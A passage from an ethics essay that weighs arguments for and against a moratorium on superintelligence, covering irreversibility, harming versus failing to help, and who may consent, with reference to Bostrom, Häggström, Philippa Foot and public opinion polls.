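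### Three proposed asymmetries

Abstainers often argue that even if both sides impose something, the impositions differ in kind. One proposed difference is that governments can lift a moratorium if it came too soon, whereas extinction is permanent.

This is true of humanity as a whole, but not of each person. Someone who dies of cancer during a ten-year moratorium doesn't get another chance when it ends. Moratoria can also outlast their purpose. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer to wait a few more years, and each generation of officials could find its own reasons for delay. A strict international ban would be especially hard to reverse, because no country could continue development and show that it was safe. He also warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a ban could push the world towards totalitarianism, which might also be hard to reverse.

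Governments could reduce these dangers by giving a moratorium an expiry date, so that it ended unless they renewed it. But this would let one reluctant government end a ban that was still needed. Bostrom's model of safety testing supports a rule of launching early if tests go well and waiting longer if they don't, which is closer to a conditional moratorium than to a fixed delay.

Another proposed difference is that builders would cause harm, while a ban would only withhold a benefit. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save. The philosopher Philippa Foot described a driver who is hurrying to rescue five people and finds someone trapped on the road ahead. The driver may not run over the one to save the five. On this view, builders may not kill abstainers to save patients, even if the patients outnumber them.

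However, Foot's driver would certainly kill the trapped person, whereas builders would impose a risk. The rule is less clear for small risks, since ambulance drivers may slightly endanger pedestrians to save a patient. Supporters of a ban would also be doing more than failing to help, because they would be holding back people trying to develop cures. Similarly, a bystander who holds back a swimmer trying to save a drowning child bears much of the responsibility for the child's death.

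Yet the bystander might be right to interfere if the rescue put other people in serious danger. Suppose the swimmer wanted to open a dam so that the water would carry the child to the bank, but this might flood a village. The villagers could stop him without being murderers. The distinction between harming and failing to help therefore gives abstainers some support, but it still matters how much danger the village faces and whether the child could be saved another way.

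The third proposed difference is that builders endanger everyone, while a ban binds only a few companies and their staff, most of whom could find other work. This is a good reply to companies that complain about lost profits or freedom. It is less persuasive as a reply to patients and poor people, because if a ban prevented a cure for a common disease, the loss could affect almost as many people as a catastrophe would.

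Both global effects depend on superintelligence being extraordinarily powerful. A system that could never kill everyone might also be unable to cure every disease, so someone who dismisses extinction as science fiction should be equally sceptical about 1,400-year lives. The two possibilities don't have to be equally likely, but a builder who counts such long lives as a benefit can't fairly ignore the risk of losing control and causing extinction.

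Of the three differences, irreversibility gives abstainers the best argument, at least for a delay with regular reviews. It supports a permanent ban much less, because such a ban would also be an attempt to make an irreversible choice for everyone who came later.

### Who may decide

Because each choice imposes something on somebody, people also disagree about who has the right to make it. Medicine usually requires a patient's informed consent, but Häggström accepts that this doesn't work for the whole world. If everyone had to agree, one person could block superintelligence forever, while any lower threshold would expose some people to the danger without their consent. He therefore asks for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his reply to Bostrom, he calls the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population"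 a reasonable minimum.

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, as quoted by Roussel and colleagues, also makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting its ban, along with "broad scientific consensus" on safety. More than 32,000 people soon signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama. Their support shows that concern crosses party lines, but the signatories are not a representative sample of the public.

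The statement doesn't define either condition. If "broad consensus" means 90% of AI researchers, a fairly small minority could keep the ban in place indefinitely. If it means 60%, builders might start while two out of five experts still expected a disaster. "Strong public buy-in" leaves open whether the relevant public is American, Chinese or worldwide.

The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the statement, polled American adults about superhuman AI. The 64% figure combines those who wanted nobody to develop it until it was proven safe and controllable with those who never wanted it developed. Only 5% supported the status quo of fast development with little regulation. The wording matters because it is easy to agree that a dangerous technology should be safe first. A question that mentioned China or a ten-year delay in curing cancer might have produced a different result.

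The wording alone is still unlikely to explain the finding. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, 63% of respondents wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In a British YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025, 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. All three polls had sponsors who favour restraint, but they got similar answers to different questions.

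The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, asked a broader question in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew didn't ask about superintelligence, and people can dislike chatbots without wanting a ban. But its results are a reason not to treat the views of Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, as the world's views.

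A reliable majority gives an elected government good reason to act, and it undermines any claim by builders that they are giving the public what it wants. Governments already restrict dangerous activities with much less than unanimous support, and a company has no general right to an exemption because it disagrees. But a majority can be wrong about the facts, and people who want superintelligence to be "safe" can't determine how dangerous a particular model is by voting.

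A majority does not have unlimited rights over a minority. If 64% of people wanted to race to superintelligence, that would not obviously entitle them to put the other 36% at serious risk of death. By the same reasoning, 64% support for a ban would not justify imprisoning researchers without a fair trial or ignoring patients harmed by the delay. The argument is somewhat stronger against the risk than against the restraint, because deaths in a catastrophe are permanent, whereas a minority that loses a vote on a ban can campaign to change it.

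American voters may legitimately restrain American companies, but they can't consent to a danger on behalf of Australians, who have no vote in American elections. Children and future generations can't vote anywhere, although they may have the most to lose from extinction. If a majority of humanity approved a launch, that would meet Häggström's minimum, but an Amish farmer who voted against it would face the same danger as everyone else.
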